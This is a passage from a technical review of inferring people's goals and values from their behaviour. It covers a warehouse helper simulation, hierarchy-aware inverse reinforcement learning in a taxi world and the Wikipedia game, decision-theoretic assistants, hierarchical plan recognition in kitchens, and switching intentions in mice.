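Experiment 2 is a simulation with no human participants. A Worker randomly picks a destination and one of that destination's item lists, then starts along an optimal route. A Helper, which has seen some earlier deliveries, starts at the left side of the warehouse between the second and third rows, where it can fetch only item 7, 8 or 9. It watches the Worker's first moves and calculates the probability that each item is on the current list. Once an item's probability passes a threshold, the Helper announces the item and goes to fetch it, and the Worker replans without it. The Helper then carries the item to the destination it considers most likely. If no item's probability passes the threshold, the Helper does nothing.

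The Helper's $\beta$ is 2, so a wasted sidestep is about 3,000 times less likely than a step ahead, rather than 26 billion times less likely. The Helper can therefore revise its guesses more easily while the Worker is still moving.

Nakahashi and colleagues tried three kinds of warehouse:

- each destination has one list, with a single item from the third row
- each destination has one list, with an item from the second row and an item from the third
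- each destination has two lists, each with a single item from the third row

For every arrangement of items, the Helper learned from a set of example paths and then assisted with 99 deliveries, nine from each of 11 starting points. This procedure was repeated five times with fresh examples. A completed delivery scored 100 points, minus 2 for each action, so sparing the Worker a four-step detour was worth 8 points. The two comparison conditions were no help and a Helper that was given the true lists.

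The restaurant-process Helper generally scored higher than Helpers using the three rival models. After only a few example paths, it did almost as well as the Helper that knew the lists. The researchers plotted the average scores but did not print the numbers. With more than two example paths, the restaurant-process Helper's score hardly depended on which examples it had seen, while the rivals' scores kept varying. A user would notice this difference, because it is hard to plan around a helper that is useful only on some days.

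Two features of the task made it easier for the Helper. The Worker always planned perfectly and immediately adapted to the Helper's announcement, which a real colleague might not do. Wrong guesses also seem to have done little harm, because the Worker carried on as before if the Helper announced an item that wasn't on the list. In a home, someone has to clear up after a wrong guess. The later household helper in *NOPA* (2023), which also uses inverse planning, puts back a fork it has picked up when it infers that the fork isn't needed on the table. *NOPA* also tested its helper with people controlling the other agent, and the ranking of the helpers it compared stayed the same.

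### Why this list and not another

In the three-factor model, the delivery to a destination is the top-level goal and the items are the subgoals. The model learns which lists go with each destination, but treats the choice of list for any one delivery as random. Nakahashi and colleagues set by hand the action model and the rule that a worker who reaches one item heads for the next. This rule comes from work on options, but the subgoals here come from the job rather than from how the worker tends to plan.

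The restaurant process does learn how often each list recurs. If seven of the last eight deliveries to A used [7] and one used [9], it gives [7] a probability of 0.87 for the next delivery and [9] a probability of 0.12. But the Helper ignores these frequencies and weights each list by the probability that the list exists. Both lists almost certainly exist here, so the Helper considers [7] and [9] about equally likely before the Worker moves. This did no harm in the simulation, where the Worker chose among its lists at random. In a real warehouse, where some orders are far more common than others, the Helper would be ignoring useful information.

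Even a Helper that used the frequencies would have no model of why the scheduler picks a list. The restaurant process gives the same probability to a set of deliveries in any order, so it could not learn that a scheduler strictly alternated between [7] and [9]. It also does not account for where the worker starts. That is reasonable when a scheduler hands out the lists, but people who choose for themselves tend to take the easier option. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the probability of a list should depend on its efficiency relative to the alternatives.

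One way to add this would be to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole lists. If the route through item 7 takes ten steps and the route through item 9 takes fourteen, then at 2 points a step and with $\beta = 0.1$, the worker would choose item 7 with probability 0.69. From another starting point, the worker could prefer item 9. People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way. *The naïve utility calculus* proposes that people jointly infer the costs and rewards behind an action, and reports that a model of this kind matches their judgments better than simple goal inference.

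The Helper still could not infer from efficiency what the items are for. If item 7 ran out, the Helper would have no reason to expect the worker to use a substitute, just as a recogniser whose tea recipe mentions only a kettle has no reason to expect someone to use a saucepan.

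## The taxi driver and the Wikipedia game: inferring values from people who plan with ready-made skills

In the warehouse, the worker's subgoals came from the job. People also break up tasks just to make planning easier. Someone crossing a city may consider only walking or taking a taxi, because those have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, though it would be faster. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to show how an observer can get a person's values wrong. If the observer assumes that the person considered every possible way to travel, the simplest explanation for the choice of a taxi is that the person likes sitting in taxis. An assistant that drew this conclusion would keep booking taxis for someone who would have been happy to borrow a bicycle.

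Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour and assumes that the person chooses among options as well as single actions.

### Choosing among skills

An option has a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a probability of ending in each state. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still defines options this way. Cundy and Filan treat a single action as an option that ends after one step, so the Boltzmann formula covers every choice. It gives the probability $P(o \mid s, \theta)$ that the person starts option $o$ in state $s$ when the reward function is $\theta$. The value of each option accounts for mistakes the person may make later. Once the person has chosen an option, its rule picks the actions, and this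 rule is either deterministic or Boltzmann-rational with a higher $\beta$, because people carry out a practised skill more reliably than they choose between skills.

In the three-factor model, $\theta$ takes the place of the top-level goal and the current option takes the place of the subgoal. The goal-selection model is the Boltzmann choice among options, which Cundy and Filan fix by hand. The reward is still a random draw from a prior.

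### Adding up the ways to cut a path

The observer sees the person's actions but not where one option ended and the next began. The probability of a path is therefore a sum over every way of cutting it into options:

$$P(a_{1:n} \mid \theta) = \sum_i P(a_{1:n} \mid o^{(i)}) \prod_k P(o^{(i)}_k \mid s^{(i)}_k, \theta)$$

Each $i$ is one way of dividing the path into options. The first factor is the probability that those options, once chosen, produce exactly the observed actions.

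Suppose a driver takes three steps and would choose each as a single action with probability 0.3. The probability of choosing all three one at a time is 0.027. If the driver also has an option that always produces these three steps, and chooses it with probability 0.3, the path's total probability is 0.327, about 12 times as high.

This can change which values the observer infers. Suppose the three steps follow a street that is slightly out of the way, and the driver doesn't care for it. A rival reward function, under which the driver enjoys the street, gives each step a probability of 0.6, or 0.216 for all three. To an observer who ignores options, the path is eight times as likely under the rival. After five such trips, the factor is 32,768. If the observer includes the option and gives it a probability of 0.3 under both reward functions, the factor is only $0.516/0.327 \approx 1.6$ per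 trip, or about 10 after five. A few trips on which the driver could have used the street and didn't would then be enough to reject the rival.

### The taxi world

Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares with four landmarks. The driver picks up a passenger at one landmark and takes them to another. The 500 states combine the taxi's 25 possible squares, the passenger's five possible locations (the four landmarks or the taxi), and the four possible destinations. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a failed pick-up or drop-off, and gains 20 for a successful delivery.

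The observer knows all this except which squares, up to five, the driver can enter without penalty. Those squares might have little traffic, or the driver might enjoy them. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million candidate reward functions. They seem to have counted the same squares in different orders as different reward functions, since there are only 68,406 ways to choose up to five squares from 25.

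The driver's skills are useful but slightly off target. For example, the driver knows the way to a workplace one square to the right of landmark B, and may reach B by driving to work and then back one square. As the number of trips grew, an observer who knew about these skills stayed confident in the true reward, but one who assumed the driver planned only with single actions became increasingly sure it was wrong. Every trip gave the second observer the same misleading evidence, as with the street above.

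In a harder version, the observer did not know which options the driver had. It considered all 697 sets of up to three options, where each option led to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the observer that ignored options.

The comparison favours the new method, because the simulated driver planned with the assumed kind of options, and the 0.55 is for an observer with the correct $\beta$. The comparison shows how badly an observer can go wrong by ignoring skills, but it can't show that people plan this way.

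An observer can also make the opposite error. With a long enough list of possible skills, they could explain any repeated route as a habit, even one that the driver takes for pleasure. More generally, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that many pairs of reward and planning process can produce the same behaviour. In the taxi world, the short list of destinations kept this ambiguity small.

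### The Wikipedia game

Cundy and Filan took their human data from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible, using only the links on each page. The public dataset, SNAP's *Wikispeedia navigation paths*, contains 51,318 finished paths through 4,604 articles.

Players can't see the whole network, so they rarely take the shortest path. *Wikispeedia* (West, Pineau and Precup, 2009) describes a player who went from Seychelles to Great Lakes by way of Fishing, North America and Canada. A path through Asia and American English would have saved a click, but few people would think of it. Players usually head for a well-connected page first and then home in on the target. *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012) found that in games with a shortest path of three clicks, the first click took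 players from a page with about 30 links to one with 80 to 100.

Cundy and Filan modelled these habits by giving the player an option to go to each of the $m$ articles that appeared most often in one half of the paths. The top five were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. They left out paths that used the back button or took more than 20 steps. About 150 options fitted best, with $\beta = 0.4$ for choosing among options and 3.0 for carrying them out. They found this number plausible, since a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

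They then tested the model on the other half of the paths. Given the first few pages of a path, the model had to pick the player's target from two articles, the real one and another equally far from the last of those pages. Adding options raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. The gain is modest, removing about one error in ten.

A simple comparison of the articles' texts did about as well as the model with options. West and Leskovec had already reached 80% after three clicks, using hand-designed features based on what they knew about players, such as how many links a page has and how closely its text resembles the target's. Cundy and Filan's model doesn't need such features, but it also doesn't use the articles' subject matter, which players largely rely on.

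The game normally assigns the target at random, so a random goal prior is right, or very nearly. West, Pineau and Precup mention that players could also choose their own articles, and *Mining Missing Hyperlinks from Human Navigation Traces* (West, Paranjape and Leskovec, 2015) reports only 3,326 different targets among the 4,604 articles. Neither fact affects Cundy and Filan's comparison, which treats the two candidate targets as equally likely beforehand whether or not the model includes options. The four extra points therefore come from modelling how players reach a target. The game can't be used to test a model of why someone would want to read about the Great Lakes.

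Even the hierarchy of means has another possible explanation. The model plans with the full map of links, which players don't have. An option to reach the "United States" page may fit the data because players who don't know the way try a well-connected page, rather than because they are skilled at reaching that page. Both would produce similar paths, so we can't tell from the higher accuracy which explanation is true.

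### Why the cost grows so fast

A path of $n$ actions has $n-1$ places where one option might end and another begin. If any stretch could be an option, there are $2^{n-1}$ ways to divide the path, which is four for three actions and 524,288 for twenty. Cundy and Filan's procedure lists every sequence of options that fits the path, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the path's length. They considered dropping unlikely sequences during the search, but this could discard the right one if the model of the person is wrong.

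When the options are known, a program can get the same total without the list. The choice of the next option depends only on the current state, so the program can store $F(j)$, the total probability of all the ways to produce the first $j$ actions with an option ending there:

$$F(0) = 1, \qquad F(j) = \sum_{i<j} F(i) \sum_o P(o \mid s_i, \theta)\; P(a_{i+1:j} \mid o, s_i)$$

The last factor is the probability that option $o$, started in state $s_i$, produces exactly those actions and then ends. A path of twenty actions has only 210 stretches to check.

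The method also requires a lot of computation. The program must solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward, which was by far the slowest part of the Wikipedia test. If the options are unknown, it must also search over possible sets of options. There are more than $10^{285}$ ways to choose 150 destinations from 4,604 articles, and Cundy and Filan say their sampling method could not handle a search of this size.

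### Learning the skills from data

Since 2018, researchers have made more progress on learning options than on checking whether the inferred values are right. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, learn options and a reward together from demonstrations that nobody has divided into parts. They start from this rule for moving from option $z'$ to option $z$:

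$$P(z \mid s, z') = b_{z'}(s)\, P(z \mid s) + (1 - b_{z'}(s))\, \delta_{zz'}$$

This is the changing-goal rule from the maze experiments, with functions in place of constants. The chance of stopping, $b_{z'}(s)$, depends on the situation and the current option, and the choice of a new option depends on the situation. In practice, a neural network learns the whole rule at once.

Training alternates between estimating which option was active at each moment of the demonstrations and using these estimates to improve the reward and the rules for choosing options and actions. A further term in the objective encourages options that can be identified from the path, to keep the network from using a single option for everything. With this term, a simulated hopping robot scored 3,502 points on average, compared with 1,841 without it and 3,140 for the demonstrator.

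These scores measure how well the robot performs the task, not whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's goal, and the demonstrators were trained programs rather than people. The learned reward also depends on which option is active, just as the reward in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) depends on the inferred sub-task. Such a reward can give value to the taxi option itself, the mistake Cundy and Filan wanted to avoid.

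Other methods find skills without inferring a reward. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the options that make a demonstrated path most probable, and includes a "no option" state that resembles Cundy and Filan's single actions. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) finds skills from observations without a record of the actions, and combines sequences of smaller skills into larger ones. Methods like these could supply the options that Cundy and Filan had to choose by hand.

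*SPLASH!* (2025) learns rewards from human demonstrations, but its designers define the options in advance. The demonstrators also choose options directly, so the program doesn't have to infer where one option ends and the next begins.

Kim and colleagues also infer rewards from people who plan imperfectly, but they model limited foresight instead of ready-made skills. Their method trains several planners that add up the same reward over different numbers of steps, then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Compared with a standard method, it raised the accuracy of predicting the next action from 0.549 to 0.647 on the road and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway.

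However, the reward it learned was consistent with the standard method's. A better model of planning improved the predictions here without much changing what it inferred people wanted, whereas in the taxi world it changed which reward the observer inferred. The learned reward also can't be compared with what each pedestrian or driver valued, because there is no record of that, whereas the target in the Wikipedia game is recorded.

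## Task hierarchies written in advance: the hidden-goal assistant and the kitchen recogniser

Cundy and Filan's program had to infer both a person's skills and their goal. A designer who already knows how a task breaks down can write the breakdown into the program, which then only has to infer the goal. Recipes suit this approach well because anyone making carbonara has to boil pasta, so the designer can include that step without observing the cook first.

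### The hidden-goal assistant

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe a Markov decision process in which the assistant sees everything except the user's goal. The user draws a goal from a finite list at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. The user follows some rule $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which need not be good and does not take into account what the assistant believes. In an assistance game, by contrast, the user may choose actions that help the assistant infer the goal.

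The designer supplies the list of goals. The assistant learns how often the user has each goal by counting the goals reached at the end of past episodes. It adds a small amount to every count so that no goal has zero probability.

Counting alone would be too slow for learning how the user behaves, because each combination of situation and goal may come up only a few times. Fern and colleagues therefore start from the Boltzmann formula and treat its prediction $\hat\pi$ as if it were $\alpha_0$ earlier observations. If the user has since taken action $a$ on $n_a$ of $n$ occasions, the estimate is

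$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\alpha_0\, \hat\pi(a \mid s, g) + n_a}{\alpha_0 + n}$$

Suppose two doors are equally good and $\alpha_0 = 10$. The assistant first assigns each door a probability of 0.5. If the user takes the left door eight of the next ten times, the estimate for that door rises to $13/20 = 0.65$. The assistant can help from the first day and slowly learns user habits that no planner would predict.

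In terms of the three-factor model, people write the list of goals, and the assistant learns the goal prior and the action model. The choice of goal is still random, because it doesn't depend on the situation or any higher purpose.

### Why perfect help is hard to compute

Even if the assistant knew all these probabilities, finding the best way to help could take too long to be practical. Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time.

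The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses, with variables that the user and the assistant set in turn. The user's secret goal is to make one clause true, but the user sets variables at random, so the assistant can't infer the goal from the user's moves. The assistant can be certain of success only if it can make every clause true whatever values the user sets. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

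Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological because real users usually reveal their goals as they act. They therefore define a simpler class of problems in which the assistant offers to help with one action at each step, such as opening a particular door. The user accepts if the action suits the goal, which earns one point. Otherwise the user ignores the offer and loses nothing.

Computing optimal help is still PSPACE-complete here, but a short-sighted rule does nearly as well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far, then offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability.

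Each rejected offer at least halves the total weight of the remaining goals. If the offered action suited half of the weight or more, the rejection rules all of that out. If it suited less than half, then so did whatever the user did instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable action. A goal with prior probability 1/8 can therefore cost at most three rejected offers. On average, the number of rejections is at most the entropy of the goal prior,

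$$-\sum_g P(g) \log_2 P(g)$$

For four goals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, this is 1.75. An assistant that doesn't know these probabilities and treats all four goals as equally likely will face at most two rejections. With 226 goals, it will face at most seven.

This guarantee needs a user who never slips. One action that doesn't suit the true goal would remove that goal from the list for good. For practical use, Fern and colleagues return to Bayesian inference with the learned action model, which makes the true goal less probable after a slip but doesn't rule it out. The assistant then scores each of its own actions by averaging its value over the goals:

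$$H(s, a) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{observations})\; Q_g(s, a)$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of helping with action $a$ if the goal is $g$ and the assistant will know this from the next step on. The score does not include the benefit of finding out the goal through actions such as asking.

### Two games and a file browser

Twelve computer science students tested the assistant in two games. In the first, the user crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something like wood or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door before each move. It cut the user's actions by 51% or 55%, depending on how it calculated the values. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%.

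In the second game, users cooked one of eight dishes from six ingredients on two shelves. The designers wrote each recipe as a set of steps with some constraints on their order. For example, users could fetch the ingredients in any order but had to mix them before heating. The assistant could do everything except pouring, which can't be undone, and putting ingredients back. It saved 54% of the user's actions with the score above, and 64% with a version of the score calculated as if the assistant would help only once and the user would then finish alone.

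That second assumption is false, but it probably helped by making the assistant bolder. An assistant that assumes it will learn the goal after the next step calculates that waiting does little harm, and Fern and colleagues observed that this version waited until one goal was much more likely than the others. An assistant that treats the current step as its only chance to help will act on a weaker guess. That boldness could easily be a disadvantage in a kitchen where mistakes do more harm.

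Looking several steps ahead helped only a little. With simulated users in the door game, it raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference.

The last test used 810 real requests to open or save a file among 226 folders, with a simulated user who accepted any shortcut that helped. With an existing tool, which suggested three folders and did not revise them, the user needed 1.37 clicks on average. The new assistant revised its suggestions whenever the user ignored them and also considered folders the user had never opened. Together, these changes reduced the average to 1.23 clicks, and either one alone achieved less than half of this improvement. The existing tool had already provided most of the benefit, since the user needed 2.6 clicks with the standard Windows suggestion.

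### Subtasks that depend on the situation

In these tests the user had a single goal, with no subtasks between it and the actions. Natarajan, Tadepalli and Fern (2008) add layers of subtasks in *Exploiting prior knowledge in Intelligent Assistants*. In their example, a researcher submitting a paper has to write the abstract and the main text, run experiments, compile the results and turn the paper in. Whether the researcher next runs experiments or writes depends on how close the deadline is.

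This is a full goal-selection model because the probability of a subtask depends on both the larger task and the situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher chooses writing over experiments with probability 0.3 when the deadline is far off and 0.8 when it is near. An assistant that takes the date into account can open the draft when the deadline is near and leave it closed otherwise. If half of all working days are near a deadline, an assistant that ignores the date will assign writing a probability of 0.55 every day, which is hardly enough to justify opening the draft.

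The model is also *relational*, meaning that its rules apply to kinds of things rather than to particular ones. The researcher follows the same procedure for every conference, so the assistant needs only one set of probabilities for all of them. After one submission to each of five conferences, it has five examples to learn from. With a separate table for each conference, it would have only one example per table and none for a sixth conference.

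In one of the two toy games used to test the model, the user either gathers resources or attacks enemies. Gathering splits into collecting a resource and depositing it in a store of the matching type, and both include going somewhere. The designers write this structure, and the program learns the probabilities from the user's actions. It then infers the whole stack of current tasks from single moves.

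Natarajan and colleagues compared four versions of the assistant with simulated users. The version with both hierarchy and relational rules gave the most useful help, the versions with only one of them came next, and the version with neither came last. Both features made learning faster, so the assistant became useful after relatively little experience. However, the simulated users followed the written hierarchy, so the comparison shows the benefit of correct prior knowledge without testing how much a wrong hierarchy would hurt.

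The added layers also make inference require more computation. The program expands the general rules into a network with a separate variable for every object and task at every step, so it soon becomes slow if there are many objects.

### From plan libraries to task networks

Other researchers had been writing task hierarchies since the 1980s, to recognise plans rather than to help with them. Henry Kautz and James Allen used a written hierarchy of events, showing how small actions make up larger ones, and searched it for plans that would explain the observed actions. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman gave plan recognition a probabilistic form in 1993. Later systems such as PHATT (2009) kept probabilities over a written library of plans, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, most such libraries don't fully describe what each action requires and changes. For example, a library can list "chop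 the onion" as a step without recording that the cook must have an onion.

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner in 2009, and added probabilities a year later. Their program could generate plans as needed, but it had no hierarchy. In 2018 Daniel Höller and colleagues brought the hierarchy back with hierarchical task networks.

In these networks, each way of splitting a task is written as a *method*, which lists the smaller tasks and any constraints on their order. The single actions at the bottom have conditions and effects, so the program can check whether a given order would work.

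To recognise a goal, Höller and colleagues use a planner to find the optimal plan that includes all the observed actions in order, then report the goal that plan serves. Their program can determine whether a goal is possible but not how probable it is.

### Choosing, ordering and observing

Zhang and colleagues multiply the three probabilities mentioned earlier: for how the goal $G$ splits into a set of actions $N$, for the order $\pi$ of those actions from the starting state $s_0$, and for the part $o$ that the observer sees:

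$$P(o, \pi, N \mid G, s_0) = P(N \mid G)\; P(\pi \mid N, s_0)\; P(o \mid \pi)$$

In the first stage, the program multiplies together the probabilities of the methods chosen at each split. As in the earlier example, when $\beta = 1$, someone making soup chooses a method of cost 2 over one of cost 3 with probability 0.731.

The second stage treats all currently possible actions as equally likely. If the cheaper method consists of two actions that the person can do in either order, each order has probability 1/2, so the probability that the person chooses the cheaper method and follows one particular order is 0.366.

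The third stage accounts for the observer not knowing how far the person has got. If every stopping point is equally likely, someone with a two-action plan may have done none, one or both, so the chance of having done exactly one is 1/3. The probability of seeing only the first action of this plan is therefore 0.122. For a three-action plan, the 1/3 would be 1/4, so the model gives slightly more probability to goals that the person could finish soon. Earlier experiments had found that human observers also favour such goals.

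Summing over every possible plan would take too long. For each goal, Zhang and colleagues instead compare the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan the person could have made at the start. A goal loses probability if the observed actions are a strange way to pursue it.

The earlier kitchen example shows why this matters. Suppose making tea costs 4 with a kettle and 7 with a saucepan, while poaching eggs costs 8 and always needs a saucepan. If the person takes out the saucepan, Höller and colleagues' program would infer tea, because 7 is less than 8. But someone who wanted tea would have used the kettle. In the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' calculation, which uses only the costs, tea gets a weight of $e^{-(7-4)} = 0.05$ and eggs get $e^0 = 1$. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, eggs have a probability of 0.95.

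If the kettle is broken, the best plan for tea also uses the saucepan, so using the saucepan doesn't make tea a less likely goal, and the goals remain equally likely. The situation therefore affects the inference even though it is not used in the first stage to choose methods.

### How well the recogniser does

The main test was a kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which combine into 1,080 possible meals. Because the planner is slow, the program each time considered only the five meals with the lowest-cost plans that fit the observations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method identified the right meal when it was given every action so far.

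| Share of the plan seen | Höller and colleagues, single answer | Three-stage model, first choice | Three-stage model, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | **10.5** | 19.8 |
| 40% | 32.6 | **44.0** | 71.8 |
| 60% | **80.9** | 75.5 | 97.4 |
| 80% | **91.5** | 80.3 | 96.3 |

The first two columns of results give the fair comparison, because each method gets one guess there. The three-stage model is better early on and worse later. It probably does worse later because the test data came from planners that always minimise cost, while the model assumes a cook whose behaviour varies more. A version that used only plan costs did almost exactly as well as the older program on the first guess.

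Early guesses are the most useful to an assistant, but at 20% the right meal was among the five candidates only 22.3% of the time, so no ranking of the candidates could have picked it more often than that. Each case also took 24 seconds on average, long enough for a cook to do a good deal, compared with 5 seconds for the older program.

The three-stage model's early advantage on the first guess nearly disappeared when the researchers hid a fifth of the actions. It scored 4.9% against 4.0% at the 20% mark, and 21.8% against 22.0% at the 40% mark.

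Zhang and colleagues also gave all methods the same cost in this test, which removed the preference for lower-cost methods. With equal costs, the 0.731 in the soup example would have been 0.5. The results therefore don't show whether this preference, the part of the model closest to goal selection, improves recognition.

The second benchmark, Monroe, contains computer-generated plans for emergency response, with an average of 9.6 actions each. After a tenth of the plan, the right goal was among the new program's top three in 65% of cases, while the older program scored 30%. After a fifth, the figures were 90% and 65%, and after three tenths both were 100%. Some of this gap may come from the new program having three guesses while the older one returns only one. The researchers also left out the problems on which the older program took too long.

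### Actions that don't fit the plan

People cooking dinner may also answer the phone or feed the cat. A recogniser that must explain every action can fail badly when this happens. In one case, Höller and colleagues' program had correctly recognised that a person was making spaghetti carbonara. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a single extra action, adding milk to a second pot, the program inferred that the person was also making vanilla pudding. When the extra action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pot, the program found no explanation.

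Zhang and colleagues address this by allowing stray actions at the second stage. Each stray action makes the observed order less probable, because the person had more actions to choose from. For example, if two actions can come in either order, each order has a probability of 1/2. Adding a stray action that can come at any point makes six possible orders, each with a probability of 1/6. The milk therefore makes carbonara less likely but doesn't rule it out. The program can then compare "carbonara and a stray action" with "carbonara and pudding", and the second may be right.

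This result is so far theoretical, because it needs a planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy, and Zhang and colleagues did not have one. Their experiment shows that the older program fails, without establishing that the new one succeeds.

### How people break tasks down

To support their preference for methods that need less computation, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025). We normally see only a person's actions and have to guess at the plan behind them. Correa and colleagues had people write their plans down as programs for a robot that must visit and switch on all the lights on a grid. Each program could use five basic actions and up to four subroutines (named groups of instructions).

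One task took 18 actions. A popular solution put "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" in a subroutine and used it three times, which cut the program to 13 instructions. Participants generally preferred solutions with fewer actions and shorter programs, which fits the idea that people split tasks in ways that take little effort.

However, they reused subroutines more than this would predict. Fewer people wrote an alternative program that used its subroutine only twice, though neither its length nor its number of actions gave a reason to avoid it. Correa and colleagues explain this with a prior under which each use of a subroutine makes further uses more likely, much like the restaurant process in the warehouse experiment. The model with this prior predicted participants' programs best.

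A recogniser could use this idea. Suppose a cook can chop vegetables with a knife or a machine, with equal effort. Zhang and colleagues' model gives the knife a probability of 0.5 for each vegetable, even if the cook used it for the last three. A simple reuse rule that treats the initial even odds as one earlier observation would give a probability of $3.5/4 = 0.875$.

The evidence is somewhat indirect. Participants had to drag every instruction into place, so a shorter program saved them work, but someone making soup doesn't have to write a program first.

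### Who writes the hierarchy

All of these assistants and recognisers need someone to describe the tasks in advance. Monroe has only 10 kinds of goal, but describing them takes 46 methods and 30 kinds of action. A real household would need far more, and its members would do many things differently from the designer. Fern and colleagues say it is unclear how their assistant could learn the list of goals by observation, because it cannot observe goals directly. They add that an incomplete list can still be useful, which seems right for file folders and recipes. The claim is less convincing for open-ended work, where users most need help with tasks that nobody anticipated.

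*Learning a Hierarchical Planner from Humans in Multiple Generations* (2023) spreads the work by building the library from interactions with ordinary users. A user gives the agent a goal and a hint in everyday language. The library stores ways of breaking such goals into smaller goals or single actions, and may hold several for the same goal. The agent searches for a new way to reach each smaller goal, so it can adapt when the surroundings change and a fixed list of actions would fail. The library is meant to help the agent act, but a recogniser could use it as a source of methods, which would then reflect how its own users break up their tasks.

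## Goals that switch: latent intentions in mice and in economic games

Researchers who study animals can't specify in advance what a mouse will do in a maze, so they have to learn its goals, and when it changes them, from its behaviour. Their models learn how goals are selected, which the maze and warehouse models left random. In the learned models, an *intention* is the unobserved goal that the animal or person is currently pursuing, and each intention has its own reward function.

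### Learning goals and switches together

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, call their method hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The animal chooses its moves by the Boltzmann formula under its current intention. Between moves it may change intention, with probabilities from a table $\Lambda$:

$$P(g_t = j \mid g_{t-1} = i) = \Lambda_{ij}$$

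This is a hidden Markov chain because the next intention depends only on the current one and the observer sees neither. The changing-goal model from the maze experiments has the same form but a single switching rate. Here each switch from one intention to another has its own rate, so a mouse can go from thirsty to tired more often than from tired to thirsty.

To learn the rewards, the program needs to know which moves belong to which intention, but to sort the moves it needs the rewards. It therefore starts from a guess and alternates:

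1. For every move, calculate the probability that each intention was active, using the moves before and after it.
2. Refit each intention's reward to the moves that probably belong to it.
3. Set $\Lambda_{ij}$ to the expected number of changes from $i$ to $j$, divided by the expected number of steps that started in $i$.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Suppose a mouse is equally likely to be thirsty or tired, and it turns towards the water. A thirsty mouse makes this turn with probability 0.6 and a tired one with probability 0.2. The probability that the mouse is thirsty rises to

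$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

If the mouse keeps its intention with probability 0.9, the predicted probability that it will be thirsty at the next step is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$.

During fitting, the program can also use later turns to revise its estimates for earlier ones. If the next turn is also towards the water, with the same likelihoods, the probability that the mouse was already thirsty at the first turn rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Estimated from these two turns alone, the chance of staying thirsty would be 0.96, so step 3 would raise the current value of 0.9 if the other recordings were similar.

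Despite the method's name, its hierarchy has only intentions and actions. It has no top-level goal for whose sake the mouse adopts an intention.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Most of this work uses recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The mice roamed a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes and made about 2,000 choices an hour. Ten mice were short of water and could drink from a port at one dead end. Another ten had enough water and no port.

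Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled these mice with a reward that varies smoothly instead of switching:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a map of how rewarding every place is, and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ drifts slightly at each step. For the thirsty mice, the inferred maps were a "water" map and a "home" map. After about six seconds, the home node at the entrance became more rewarding than the water port. For the other mice, the inferred maps were a "home" map and an "explore" map.

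Zhu and colleagues fitted their switching model to 200 runs by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, keeping a fifth of each set for testing. A model with two intentions best balanced fit and simplicity in both groups. The researchers named the thirsty mice's intentions "thirsty" and "tired", and the other group's "exploring" and "tired". An exploring mouse was more likely to become tired at the next step than to keep exploring, and once tired, it usually stayed tired.

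The switching model predicted the test runs better than the smooth one in both groups. Zhu and colleagues conclude that sudden switches may describe natural decisions better than gradual change. But two other differences between the models could explain the result.

In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method beat the smooth model even when each had only one intention, so switching between intentions could not explain the difference. They credit the result to their more exact way of solving for the reward.

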